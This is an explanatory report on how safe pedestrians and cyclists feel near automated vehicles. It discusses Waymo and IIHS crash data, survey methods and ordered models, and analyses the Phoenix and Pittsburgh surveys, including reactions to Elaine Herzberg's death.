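# How Safe Cyclists and Pedestrians Feel Near Automated Vehicles

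## What perceived safety means and how it is measured

Perceived safety is how safe people say they feel, or expect to feel, in a given situation. It matters to transport planners because people who feel unsafe on a street may stop walking or cycling there, regardless of the accident rate. Since 2017, researchers have asked pedestrians and cyclists about their perceived safety near automated vehicles, meaning vehicles whose computer does all the driving, at least within a set area. Four questions recur in this research: whether cycling near these vehicles feels less safe than walking or driving near them, whether women and men differ and why, whether fear of hacking or terrorism makes people feel less safe, and whether people feel safer after encountering the vehicles on the street.

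### Automated vehicles in late 2026

Many new cars sometimes steer and brake for themselves but are not automated vehicles in this sense. SAE International, an engineering body, ranks vehicles by how much of the driving the machine does, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety explains the scale in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026). A Level 2 system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, is driver assistance, so a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, which is very rare, the person may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle needs no human supervision under certain conditions, such as inside a mapped district. A Level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere in any conditions, but none exists yet. The automated vehicles that pedestrians meet today are Level 4, and most of them are robotaxis, which carry paying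 passengers and usually have nobody at the wheel. Someone who reads "self-driving car" in a questionnaire may well picture a Level 2 car with an inattentive owner and report their fear of that instead.

The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In June it provided more than 500,000 paid trips a week with 3,500 vehicles in 11 cities, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) puts it in 15 cities by November, while Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) gives 13 "operating areas", so the total depends on how the boundaries are drawn. Tesla had driverless robotaxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas by June. The Chinese operators Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide run services in China and have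 been expanding abroad. WeRide began fully driverless rides in Abu Dhabi in November 2025 (Claims Journal, 2025), and IMO (2026), a mobility institute in St. Gallen, describes pilots by WeRide and Apollo Go in Switzerland.

California barred Waymo from its freeways on November 11, 2026, after the company's cars drove into construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets too. This changes little for pedestrians and cyclists, who are seldom on freeways. If anything, it moves some trips back onto the streets they use.

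### The view from outside the car

Most early opinion research on automated vehicles asked people whether they would ride in one. Pedestrians and cyclists, however, are vulnerable road users, meaning no vehicle body protects them, and a collision that would dent a car can put them in hospital. They also cannot choose which cars pass them, whereas a nervous passenger can book a human driver instead. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reported on a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, of whom only 5% had recently used a driverless ride service. Waymo's cars are a familiar sight in the county, so nearly everyone who encounters them does so from outside.

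People crossing a road often look for the driver's face, a nod or a wave to learn whether the driver has seen them, and they can't do this when the driver's seat is empty. Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, reports the company's crash figures with some sympathy but still finds it unnerving that the vehicles do not respond to a shout.

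Perceived safety overlaps with trust and comfort, and studies do not always distinguish between them. Trust is the belief that the vehicle will behave safely. Comfort is broader and can fall because of noise, crowding or irritation. A person can trust a robotaxi and still feel unsafe near it. For example, a cyclist may be sure the car will never run a red light but feel unsafe swinging out into traffic because it has stopped in the bike lane. Streetsblog NYC (2026) describes a San Francisco lawsuit over a roughly similar case, in which a Waymo pulled into a bike lane to let out a passenger, whose door then hit the cyclist who is now suing. Trust also differs between people who have ridden in robotaxis and people who have not, and researchers cannot infer a cyclist's sense of safety from a passenger's trust.

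Measured risk is the rate at which people get hurt. It and perceived safety can change independently. One widely reported death, such as that of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle struck in 2018, may change how safe millions of people feel, even though a single death is little evidence of the rate. Most of the Los Angeles respondents doubted that robotaxis were safe, but judging whether they were right requires injury data.

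### The injury record

In practice, this record covers only Waymo, because other operators do not publish enough mileage to calculate a rate. Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian and 9 that injured a cyclist. The company estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 and 65 such crashes, respectively, over the same distance, which gives reductions of 93% and 86%.

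Waymo bases those human figures on police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas. It raises the number to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report, and weights the result towards the parts of town where its cars drive most. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, but leaves out those without contact, such as when a cyclist swerves around a robotaxi and falls without touching it. It also leaves out near misses, which are presumably a large part of what makes a cyclist feel unsafe.

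In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers for IIHS, which is independent of the robotaxi companies. They read the narratives of 736 crashes in the reports that operators must file with the federal government, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each one. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Only four of the 64 involved a pedestrian or a cyclist. The table compares the two sources; the human figures in the IIHS rows are the study's human crash rates multiplied by Waymo's 50 million miles.

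| Crashes with | Source | Waymo cars | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Waymo | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
| Pedestrians | Teoh and colleagues | 1 | about 4.2 | 76% fewer |
| Cyclists | Waymo | 9 | 65 | 86% fewer |
| Cyclists | Teoh and colleagues | 3 | about 2.5 | 19% more |

Four crashes are too few to show whether automated vehicles hit cyclists and pedestrians more or less often than human drivers do. In the IIHS study, the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to 269% more for cyclists, and from 97% fewer to 69% more for pedestrians.

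The human benchmarks also differ, though less obviously. Waymo's implies about 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles of human driving, while the IIHS study has 0.08 pedestrian crashes of any severity. Waymo's allowance for unreported injuries explains some of this gap. Its weighting towards busy districts probably does too, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over whole urban areas, including suburbs where few people walk. At the lower IIHS rates, human drivers would have hit about 23 pedestrians and 14 cyclists over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. This estimate is crude and biased against Waymo, whose cars drive where more people walk. Even so, Waymo's count of 7 for pedestrians is far below 23, while chance could explain the difference between its 9 for cyclists and the expected 14. The evidence that robotaxis injure fewer pedestrians therefore looks solid, but the evidence for cyclists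 depends more on how the benchmark is built.

Outside experts mostly accept that Waymo's cars have a lower crash rate than human drivers, but they disagree about what this shows. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, objects in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that "no one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet", and Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths alone. Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that the average human driver is too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not make a vehicle "safe". Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

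The Center for Auto Safety's podcast episode *Autonomously Unsafe?* (2026) contains the mistaken complaint that Waymo's statistics exclude crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. The headline injury figures include them, although a separate chart of how hard the collisions were does not.

### Four kinds of study

Researchers have gone about measuring the feeling in four main ways.

Hypothetical surveys are the cheapest method. Respondents, most of whom have never seen an automated vehicle, imagine walking or cycling near one and rate how safe they would feel. These surveys can reach thousands of people and compare groups, such as women and men or cyclists and drivers. They measure attitudes to the idea of automated vehicles, which recent news may influence more than anything on the street does. A low rating for cycling near automated vehicles means little without a baseline rating for conventional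 cars, because many people feel unsafe cycling near any car, so the informative result is the difference between the two ratings.

People who live where automated vehicles run can draw on some experience when answering a survey, but surveying them introduces a selection problem. Those who have encountered many robotaxis tend to live in city centres and may be younger or keener on technology, and those who have ridden in one presumably trusted it enough to get in. If such people feel safer, direct experience may have reassured them, or they may have felt that way from the start. Surveying the same people before and after they encounter the vehicles would help to separate the two explanations. Surveying a new sample each year shows how opinion in a city changes, but not which people changed their minds. Many of these surveys, and many surveys about hypothetical encounters, also rely on convenience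 samples of volunteers or people who are easy to reach, such as members of a cycling club. These people may differ from other residents in the attitudes being studied.

A labelled video experiment addresses selection bias by showing everyone the same traffic encounters. The researchers vary only whether they describe the car as driving itself, so any consistent difference in the ratings, called autonomy bias, must come from the label. This method isolates prejudice for or against the technology better than other measures, but the viewers are in no danger, and a real robotaxi may brake or creep forward in ways that the filmed car did not.

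In a street experiment, people cross in front of a real vehicle or ride beside one. Sometimes a hidden human driver makes the car appear to drive itself. Researchers can record participants' behaviour as well as their answers, such as whether they hesitate, how large a gap they accept and where they look. The samples are usually small and the speeds low. Participants who know they are in a study may also reasonably assume that nobody will let the car hit them.

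Researchers cannot assign participants' gender in any of these designs, and they rarely assign participants to live among robotaxis for months. To study either factor, they rely on statistical adjustment, and many use the same model.

### The ordered model

Respondents usually answer on a ranked scale, such as five options from "very unsafe" to "very safe". Numbering the answers 1 to 5 and averaging them assumes that the step from "very unsafe" to "unsafe" is as big as the step from "neutral" to "safe", and there is no particular reason to believe that. An ordered model avoids this assumption. It places each person's feeling of safety on a continuous line that the researcher cannot observe. Cut-points called thresholds divide the line into five ranges, one for each answer.

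The feeling has two parts. The first is an index, written xb, where x stands for what the researcher knows about the person (age, gender, whether they have met an automated vehicle) and b for the weight of each item, which the researcher estimates from the data. The second part is random and covers everything else. If the random part follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the probability of giving answer k is

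P(answer = k) = F(t_k − xb) − F(t_(k−1) − xb)

Here t_k is the threshold at the top of answer k's stretch, t_(k−1) is the threshold at the bottom, and F(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies below z. The first term is the probability that the feeling falls below the upper threshold. Subtracting the second term, the probability that it falls below the lower threshold, leaves the probability that it falls between the two. The bottom answer has no lower limit and the top answer has no upper limit, so the five probabilities add up to one.

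In an invented example to illustrate the size of effect to expect, the four thresholds are −1.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. One person has an index of 0, and another is identical except for a factor that lowers the index by 0.3.

| Answer (invented data) | Index 0 | Index −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Very unsafe | 11.5% | 18.4% |
| Unsafe | 23.0% | 27.6% |
| Neutral | 31.1% | 29.8% |
| Safe | 24.8% | 18.7% |
| Very safe | 9.7% | 5.5% |

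The first person answers "safe" or better when the feeling exceeds 0.4, which has probability 1 − F(0.4), or 34.5%. The second person's probability is 1 − F(0.7), or 24.2%. The coefficient of −0.3 therefore lowers the probability of answering "safe" or better by about ten percentage points.

The change would not be the same for everyone. Someone with an index of 1.4 answers "safe" or better 84.1% of the time, and the same factor lowers that by about eight points, to 75.8%. For someone with an index of −1.6, it drops from 2.3% to 1.1%. So a coefficient gives the direction of an effect, but its size in percentage points depends on the person's starting index. The share of "neutral" answers hardly changes in the table, because about as many people move from "neutral" to "unsafe" as from "safe" to "neutral".

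The ordered probit uses the normal curve. The ordered logit uses a similar curve with heavier tails, and its coefficients are roughly 1.7 times as large on the same data, so a coefficient of 0.5 in a logit study and 0.3 in a probit study may describe the same effect.

Both versions, in their usual form, assume that everyone has the same thresholds. That is a strong assumption about how people talk about fear. If men tick "safe" at a lower level of felt security than women do, the model will show a gender difference in feeling, when men and women may differ only in how they use the word.

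## The Phoenix survey on driving, cycling and walking near automated vehicles

In an early survey, *Perceptions of safety on a shared road*, Pyrialakou, Gkartzonikas and colleagues (2020) asked people in the Phoenix area of Arizona how safe they would feel driving, cycling or walking near an automated vehicle. The researchers saw a lack of rigorous research on how people who share the road with these vehicles perceive their safety. Phoenix was a good place to ask because companies had been testing automated vehicles there for years, and Waymo began selling rides in the area at the end of 2018.

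The best-known failure of automated driving also happened in the Phoenix area. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe as she pushed a bicycle across a road.

*Autonomy bias* (Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2024) and *Examining Perceptions of Autonomous Transit from the Perspective of Multi-Use Path Users* (Svendsen and Fatmi, 2023) later summarised the results, but they give only their direction, with no percentages or coefficients. Neither paper describes the sample, question wording, answer scale or statistical model, or says whether people answered before or after Herzberg's death. The timing could matter a good deal, since anyone answering afterwards had a vivid local example in mind. Even if people did answer afterwards, a single survey could not show how much the death had lowered the ratings, because that requires an earlier survey for comparison.

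Respondents judged cycling near an automated vehicle less safe than walking near one. Neither summary includes a ranking for driving. Women felt less safe than men, and people with prior experience of automated vehicles felt safer than those without. Svendsen and Fatmi also cite the study among those in which older people were less trusting. They cite it as an exception on income and employment, because people with higher incomes or full-time jobs were more interested in automated vehicles in some other surveys, while the Phoenix results showed the opposite pattern. These findings may not conflict, because a well-paid commuter could like the idea of being driven to work and still dislike walking past the same car.

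### Who was imagining the bicycle

The two summaries describe the cycling result differently. Gill and colleagues describe a comparison of activities, in which encounters on a bicycle seemed less safe than encounters on foot. Svendsen and Fatmi describe a comparison of people, in which pedestrians showed more trust than cyclists. The Phoenix paper's title fits the first reading better. If the same respondents rated each activity, differences in temperament don't affect the comparison, because a nervous person would give lower safety ratings to every activity. The drawback is that many of them were rating something they never do.

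Gill and colleagues object that the study did not control for respondents' travel habits, which can strongly affect how safe one way of travelling seems relative to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who never cycle rate walking near an automated vehicle at 3.1 out of 5 and cycling near one at 2.2, while regular cyclists rate both at 3.1. If one respondent in ten cycles regularly, the average rating for cycling is about 2.3, and the survey shows a gap of 0.8, though regular cyclists feel none. In Gill and colleagues' own British Columbia sample, 31% cycled at least several times a month. With that share of cyclists and the same ratings from each group, the gap shrinks to 0.6. So the size of the gap depends partly on how many people in the city ride bicycles.

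The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because regular cyclists know what a close pass feels like and might rate cycling lower than people who have never experienced one.

Some evidence suggests that travel habits matter less than this. Gill and colleagues list three studies in which trust, comfort or perceived safety near automated vehicles did not differ significantly between people who drove, cycled or walked. *The Perception of Autonomous Vehicles’ Traffic Safety Impact on People with Disability* (Deka, Blickstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a telephone survey of 1,001 adults in New Jersey that examined how often they walked and cycled. Only gender and familiarity with automated vehicles consistently predicted how respondents expected the vehicles to affect safety.

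These findings weaken the objection but don't rule it out. They concern whether cyclists view automated vehicles in general differently from other people. Someone's cycling habits could still affect how much worse cycling near these vehicles seems to them than walking, even if those habits don't affect their general view.

A more direct remedy is to question people who are out cycling. Svendsen and Fatmi did roughly this on the Okanagan Rail Trail, a car-free path through Kelowna, British Columbia, where they stopped users and asked about a proposal to run small automated transit vehicles along it. Of the 718 people who gave usable answers, 91% often cycled on the trail. A third said the technology would make them uncomfortable, but 83% wanted the vehicles to have their own right-of-way, and 72% opposed taking space from cyclists and pedestrians for them. The respondents seem to have objected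 more to sharing the space than to the automation. But a shuttle on a path that has never had motor traffic differs from a car on a Phoenix road, so cyclists in Phoenix might have answered differently.

The Kelowna survey also shows how much the way answers are collected can affect the results. Of the 535 people who answered on the trail, 56% supported the proposal, while 52% of the 183 who took a form home and answered online opposed it. People may be more agreeable in front of an interviewer, or those with stronger objections may have been more likely to answer later.

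### The missing human driver

Controlling for travel habits would not show whether the Phoenix respondents were reacting to automation. To find out, a survey also needs baseline ratings for conventional cars.

Write S(c, a) for the average safety rating of cycling near an automated vehicle and S(w, a) for walking near one. S(c, h) and S(w, h) are the ratings for the same activities near a human-driven car. The Phoenix ranking rests on

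S(c, a) − S(w, a)

which is negative if cycling feels less safe. The extra effect of automation on cyclists is

[S(c, a) − S(c, h)] − [S(w, a) − S(w, h)]

The first bracket is the change in a cyclist's rating when a computer replaces the human driver, and the second is the same change for a pedestrian. Three invented cities show how little we can learn about this quantity from the Phoenix comparison. In all three, people rate walking at 3.1 whether a human or a computer is driving, so the second bracket is zero.

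| Invented city | Cycling, automated vehicle | Cycling, human driver | Gap between cycling and walking near automated vehicles | Extra effect of automation on cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 2.4 | −0.7 | 0 |
| B | 2.4 | 3.0 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| C | 2.4 | 2.0 | −0.7 | +0.4 |

A survey that asked only about automated vehicles would find the same gap of 0.7 in each city, even though automation makes no difference to how safe cyclists feel in city A, makes them feel less safe in city B and makes them feel safer in city C. As in city C, Pittsburgh respondents in BikePGH's *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019) felt safer beside automated vehicles than beside human drivers.

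A good follow-up in Phoenix would have asked people how often they walk and cycle, how safe they feel doing each in today's traffic, and then how their answers would change if some of the cars drove themselves. The ranking is believable as a description of what people in Phoenix expected, but it is weak evidence that automated vehicles pose a special problem for cyclists.

The gender result needs the same comparison, because women may feel less safe than men near all traffic. Other studies do support the pattern. Gender was one of the two consistent predictors in New Jersey, and Gill and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Deb and others in which women were less willing to cross in front of automated vehicles. They also cite an exception, Nair and Bhat (2021), who found that gender affected perceived safety only indirectly, through anxiety about the technology.

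That exception shows why the other variables in a regression matter. If women worry more about hackers and the regression includes that worry, the gender coefficient measures only the part of the difference between men and women that the worry does not explain. Two studies that include different variables could therefore report different gender effects even if their populations feel the same.

### What counted as experience

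Phoenix respondents with prior experience of automated vehicles tended to feel safer near them, and Gill and colleagues list several other studies with the same result. The selection problem and differences in memory make it hard to tell whether encountering the cars reassured people. Someone who likes the technology is more likely to recognise a test vehicle, remember it and report it than a less interested neighbour, who may have walked past the same car without noticing it.

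Evidence from New Jersey gives a rough check on the Phoenix finding. The state did not allow automated vehicles on its roads when Deka and colleagues published their report, so few residents can have become familiar with them on local streets. Most of those who were familiar with them must have read about them, seen them on television or worked with related technology. Familiarity still predicted what people thought about safety. Some of the Phoenix association could therefore also come from interest and knowledge, and encounters on the street may contribute less than the word "experience" suggests. Svendsen and Fatmi list the Phoenix finding under "exposure/familiarity" and rightly say only that there may be a positive correlation.

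The experience of meeting an automated vehicle has also changed. Before 2020, most automated vehicles around Phoenix carried a safety driver, an employee who sat at the wheel to take over if needed, so a pedestrian could still look for a face behind the windscreen. A safety driver did not guarantee safety, since the car that killed Herzberg had one, but did make the encounter look much like meeting any other car. In *Points of reference*, Chari (2024) describes seeing cars with empty driver's seats in Phoenix every day by August 2024, but seldom riding in them because they cost more than Uber or Lyft.

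Researchers running a new survey in Phoenix would have to ask people how often they meet automated vehicles and what happened when they did, because they could hardly divide people by whether they have ever met one. The old result is little guide to how people feel after meeting empty cars hundreds of times, including some encounters that will have been irritating.

### Hackers and terrorists

The Phoenix survey also covered concern about hackers and terrorists, but neither later paper reports the results. One would expect people who worried more about such attacks to have felt less safe near the vehicles. If so, the simplest explanation would be that imagining a stranger taking remote control of a car and steering it into a crowd makes a person feel less safe on the pavement.

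Feeling unsafe could just as well lead people to say they worry about hacking. Someone who already feels uneasy near a driverless car may seize on hacking as the reason when a survey asks about it, and might have agreed just as readily if asked about software faults. Something similar probably happens with views on regulation. In *Factors influencing safety perceptions of sharing roadways with autonomous vehicles*, Rahman, Dey and colleagues (2023) found that people in Pittsburgh who wanted stricter rules for automated vehicles felt less safe near them. They probably wanted the rules because they were afraid.

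General distrust of new technology could also produce the link between worry about hackers and perceived safety, without either causing the other. Suppose that distrust has a correlation of 0.6 with worry and −0.6 with perceived safety, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect relationship. If nothing else connects worry and perceived safety, their correlation will be 0.6 × −0.6, or −0.36, which would be highly statistically significant in a survey of several hundred people. Yet convincing everyone that the cars could not be hacked would not make anyone feel safer.

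Adding a measure of general distrust to the regression helps only as far as the measure is accurate. One or two questions about technology measure distrust crudely, so the estimated effect of worry about hackers will still include some of the effect of distrust. Asking about ordinary cars also helps. In a University of Michigan survey of more than 500 Americans, reported by Automotive Fleet, most people had the same cybersecurity worries about conventional vehicles as about self-driving ones. If worry about the hacking of ordinary cars predicts feeling unsafe near automated vehicles as well as worry about the hacking of automated ones does, the link probably has little to do with automation.

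Comparing the Phoenix ratings for driving, cycling and walking is another way to check whether fear of attack lowers perceived safety. A hijacked car used as a weapon mainly threatens pedestrians and cyclists, since people in other cars have some protection. Fear of attack should therefore lower the ratings for walking and cycling more than the rating for driving, while general distrust should lower all three by similar amounts. The check isn't conclusive, because nervous respondents might feel any threat more keenly outside a car.

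Researchers could get a clearer answer from an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of the respondents see a news report about a hacked car before everyone is asked how safe they would feel. Because of the random assignment, prior distrust could not explain a difference between the groups. The experiment would still measure the effect of a recent reminder, which may fade within days, and a pedestrian waiting at a crossing may not be thinking about hackers at all.

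## The Pittsburgh surveys of cyclists and pedestrians before and after a fatal crash

Uber began testing automated vehicles on Pittsburgh's streets in September 2016. Early in 2017, BikePGH, a local cycling advocacy group, asked people who walk and cycle how safe they felt near the test cars and near human drivers, a comparison that is missing for Phoenix. The group repeated the survey two years later. Between the two surveys, one of Uber's automated vehicles killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, which was the event most likely to have frightened people.

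Both surveys relied on volunteers. According to BikePGH's *AV Survey Results 2017* (2017), the group first emailed its 2,900 donor-members, of whom 321 replied. It then opened the survey to everyone and collected another 798 responses through its website, social media and a few news articles, for a total of 1,119. In 2019 BikePGH recruited in much the same way and received 795 responses, nearly half of them from members. It did not track the same people across the two surveys. The 2019 respondents were also unusually interested in the subject, since 73% said they followed news about automated vehicles to a moderate or large extent.

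### Ratings beside automated and human-driven cars

In both years, respondents felt safer beside automated vehicles than beside human drivers. The table shows the share who answered "safe" or "very safe", as reported in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Bike Pittsburgh survey* (2019).

| Felt safe or very safe beside | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles | just under 60% | 61.4% |
| Human-driven cars | about 30% | 17.2% |

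*Does non-motorists' safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change* (Ogungbire and Pulugurtha, 2023) gives the full counts for the 726 people who completed the 2019 questionnaire. The counts confirm that 62% felt safe or very safe near automated vehicles and 17% near human-driven cars. On the survey's scale from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe), the average ratings were 3.7 for automated vehicles and 2.7 for human-driven cars. The 17% is low partly because 45% of respondents gave human drivers the middle rating. The share who felt unsafe or very unsafe was 38% near human drivers and 15% near automated vehicles.

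The 2017 figures are less reliable. BikePGH wrote that those respondents felt only "slightly more comfortable" around automated vehicles, an odd description of 60% against 30%. It also called the later fall in the ratings of human drivers slight, though it was about 13 percentage points in the newspaper's figures. If the newspaper is right, that fall is the only real change in the table. The rise for automated vehicles is less than two points, and two random samples of these sizes could easily differ by four points by chance.

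A larger share of members in 2019 might explain some of the fall, if cycling campaigners dislike drivers more than other people do, but it can't explain all of it. The members' mailing supplied 29% of the 2017 answers. Even if none of those members had felt safe around human drivers, about 42% of the other respondents must have, and an equal mix of the same two groups would still have produced 21% in 2019. The questions may also have changed. BikePGH's *Autonomous Vehicle Survey of Bicyclists and Pedestrians in Pittsburgh*, which describes the public dataset, says only that the group kept many of them "similar". Or people may have become more critical of human drivers once they had something to compare them with.

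The 2019 gap between automated and human-driven cars is too large to be due to chance, but the two groups aren't fully comparable. "Human-driven cars" covers every driver in the city, including drunk and angry ones, and a cyclist asked about them probably remembers the worst. The automated vehicles were a small test fleet with a paid employee at the wheel. Many respondents had never knowingly encountered one, so they had to compare an imagined car with drivers they dealt with every day.

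The published results also can't show whether cycling felt less safe than walking, as it did in Phoenix. In 2019, BikePGH asked one question about how safe people felt "sharing the road" with automated vehicles and another about human-driven cars, but didn't ask about cycling and walking separately. The figures reported for 2017 don't separate them either. The Post-Gazette calls all the respondents bicyclists, but BikePGH had invited pedestrians too, and many people in Pittsburgh are both.

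### Encounters and complaints

BikePGH asked people separately whether they had encountered an automated vehicle while cycling and while walking. The proportion who had shared the road with one while cycling rose from 35% in 2017 to 53% in 2019, and the proportion who had encountered one while walking rose from 46% to 61%.

Experience could still affect how safe people feel, even though the safety ratings stayed nearly flat during this rise. If meeting an automated vehicle while cycling made a person ten percentage points more likely to feel safe, an 18-point rise in the share of people who had met one would lift the overall share who feel safe by only 1.8 points. The observed change was about that size, which is also small enough to be noise.

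The encounter question was hard to answer accurately. In Ogungbire and Pulugurtha's counts, 14% of respondents were unsure whether they had cycled near an automated vehicle, and 8% whether they had walked near one. BikePGH pointed out in 2017 that even someone who recognised a test car could not tell whether the computer or the employee was driving it. An employee may therefore have been driving in some of the encounters that people praised or complained about.

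Most of the comments in 2017 were neutral or favourable. People liked that the cars kept to the speed limit, signalled their turns and did not block crosswalks, and several thought that one car driving at the limit slowed everyone behind it. The biggest criticism by far, according to BikePGH, was how the companies responded to questions and complaints from the public. Pennsylvania law requires drivers to leave cyclists four feet when passing, but several riders said the test cars had left them less. One cyclist said a car had passed within six inches of him and his partner. Another reported being hit by a wing mirror on Penn Avenue, which Uber denied.

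Pedestrians complained that the cars did not stop for people waiting at crosswalks, especially where there was no traffic light. The loss of eye contact with drivers made this worse. One respondent asked, "How do I know if AI sees me?" The question is fair, because eye contact with the person behind the wheel tells a pedestrian little if that person isn't driving. Others found the cars' caution confusing because they had learned to predict aggressive drivers but could not yet predict these cars.

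By 2019 complaints about close passing had become rare, and people often called their encounters "unremarkable". BikePGH suggests that the cars had improved or that residents had got used to them. People may also have been judging a different company's driving, because Uber suspended its street tests after the Arizona crash and most encounters after that were with cars from Argo AI, another developer.

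The remaining trouble was on Railroad Street, a quiet road that cyclists use to avoid busier ones nearby. Two sets of railway tracks cross it at a shallow angle, so a bicycle wheel can slide on a rail or drop into the groove beside it. To avoid this, riders swing out and cross the rails as squarely as they can. From behind, that looks like a sudden swerve into the lane. Several riders said that automated vehicles had passed them, or kept coming towards them, without leaving room for the turn. One said that human drivers usually hang back when they see the turned front wheel, and felt sure that the test car had not recognized this cue.

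Cyclists had been crashing on those tracks for years, with and without cars nearby, and a handful of comments is not enough evidence that automated vehicles made the place more dangerous. But the comments show that someone can trust the technology in general and still feel unsafe at one particular spot, which a citywide rating from 1 to 5 cannot capture. Experience with the cars had also changed how some people rode. Several said they took extra care near them, while others admitted to testing how the cars would react.

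### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The sensors on Uber's test car detected Herzberg before the car hit her in March 2018, but it did not brake in time, and the safety driver was not watching the road. Herzberg was wheeling a bicycle, so people who walk and cycle could easily identify with her.

BikePGH's 2019 questionnaire described the fatal crash and asked how it had changed respondents' opinion of sharing the road with automated vehicles. About 60% reported no change, 37% said their opinion had become more negative and nearly 3% said it had become more positive. Ogungbire and Pulugurtha suggest that the last group may have expected the crash to push manufacturers to build safer cars.

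In their written comments, many respondents blamed Uber more than the technology. They objected to its testing practices and to what they saw as attempts to blame first Herzberg and then the safety driver. Some believed that the company had darkened the video of the crash to make Herzberg look harder to see. One wrote that the death had changed their view of Uber's leadership but not of automated vehicles. Others blamed the technology, or at least thought it wasn't ready, and one pointed out that the car had detected Herzberg but failed to act. BikePGH chose which comments to publish and does not say how many people held each view.

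Ogungbire and Pulugurtha's counts make it possible to compare how safe the three groups felt. The percentages and averages below come from those counts.

| Opinion after the crash | People | Safe or very safe beside automated vehicles | Safe or very safe beside human-driven cars | Average rating, automated | Average rating, human-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worsened | 263 | 36% | 17% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
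| Unchanged | 442 | 77% | 17% | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Improved | 21 | 90% | 5% | 4.5 | 2.5 |

People whose opinion had worsened after the crash felt much less safe beside automated vehicles than people whose opinion had not changed. Both groups rated human-driven cars almost identically, so the difference isn't just that nervous people reacted more strongly to the crash. Even people whose opinion had worsened rated automated vehicles slightly safer than human-driven ones.

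The crash probably did not cause all of the difference between the two groups. If the 263 people would have felt as safe as the 442 did without the crash, the overall share who felt safe beside automated vehicles would have been about 77% instead of 62%. But the share was just under 60% in 2017, so something else would have had to raise it by 17 points in two years while the crash lowered it by 15. That could have happened, as the cars and their reputation may both have improved. It seems more likely that many of the 263 were already wary before the crash and used the question to say so. One respondent whose opinion of Uber's cars had dropped significantly added that it "was already pretty bad".

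People are generally poor at recalling their past opinions, and the question encouraged respondents to link their current view to a death they had just read about. Measuring how much their opinions changed would require answers from the same people before and after March 2018.

Encountering automated vehicles did not noticeably keep people's opinion of them from worsening. Among respondents whose opinion worsened, 54% had cycled near an automated vehicle, compared with 55% of those whose opinion stayed the same. For walking, the figures were 59% and 65%, a difference that chance could explain. The groups differed far more on regulation. Of those whose opinion had worsened, 59% wanted a 25 mph limit for cars driving themselves, compared with 27% of those whose opinion had not.

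### The later analyses

BikePGH published the answers, without the written comments, and researchers have reused them ever since. Their papers agree on a good deal, as expected when they all analyse the same volunteers, so they don't independently confirm one another. This overlap isn't always obvious in the literature. For example, Ogungbire and Pulugurtha describe one of their results as similar to an earlier finding by Penmetsa and others, which also came from BikePGH's respondents.

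That earlier paper, *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles* (Penmetsa, Adanu and colleagues, 2019), is the main source for the claim that direct experience reassures people. Respondents who had interacted with automated vehicles expected significantly greater safety benefits from them than respondents who had not, and this held for both pedestrians and cyclists. Penmetsa and colleagues concluded that public attitudes would become more positive as encounters increased, and recommended that lawmakers allow testing on public roads to bring this about.

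The recommendation goes well beyond the data. Expecting automated vehicles to reduce injuries across society is different from feeling safe when one drives past. Also, as in Phoenix, enthusiasts may have been more likely to notice the test cars. BikePGH drew a similar conclusion in 2017 from weaker figures. Among the general public, 20% of those who had never cycled near an automated vehicle disapproved of using Pittsburgh as a test site, compared with 16% of those who had. With a sample that size, the four-point gap could be due to chance. Among members, about 10% of both groups disapproved.

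Rahman and colleagues addressed this report's question more directly by analyzing the safety rating itself. They pooled both survey rounds, fitted an ordered probit model and found that people with more exposure to automated vehicles felt safer near them. People whose opinion had not worsened after the Arizona crash also felt safer, which is almost true by definition. Subasish Das, one of the co-authors, had already published his own analysis of the survey in 2021.

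Ogungbire and Pulugurtha fitted a related model, the ordered logit, separately to people whose opinion had worsened and people whose opinion had not changed. Neither final model includes encounters with automated vehicles. This may not contradict Rahman's result, because the two studies' models include different variables. Ogungbire and Pulugurtha kept respondents' expectations about traffic injuries and their approval of testing in Pittsburgh, which may account for any effect of encounters, much as worry about hackers can account for part of a gender difference.

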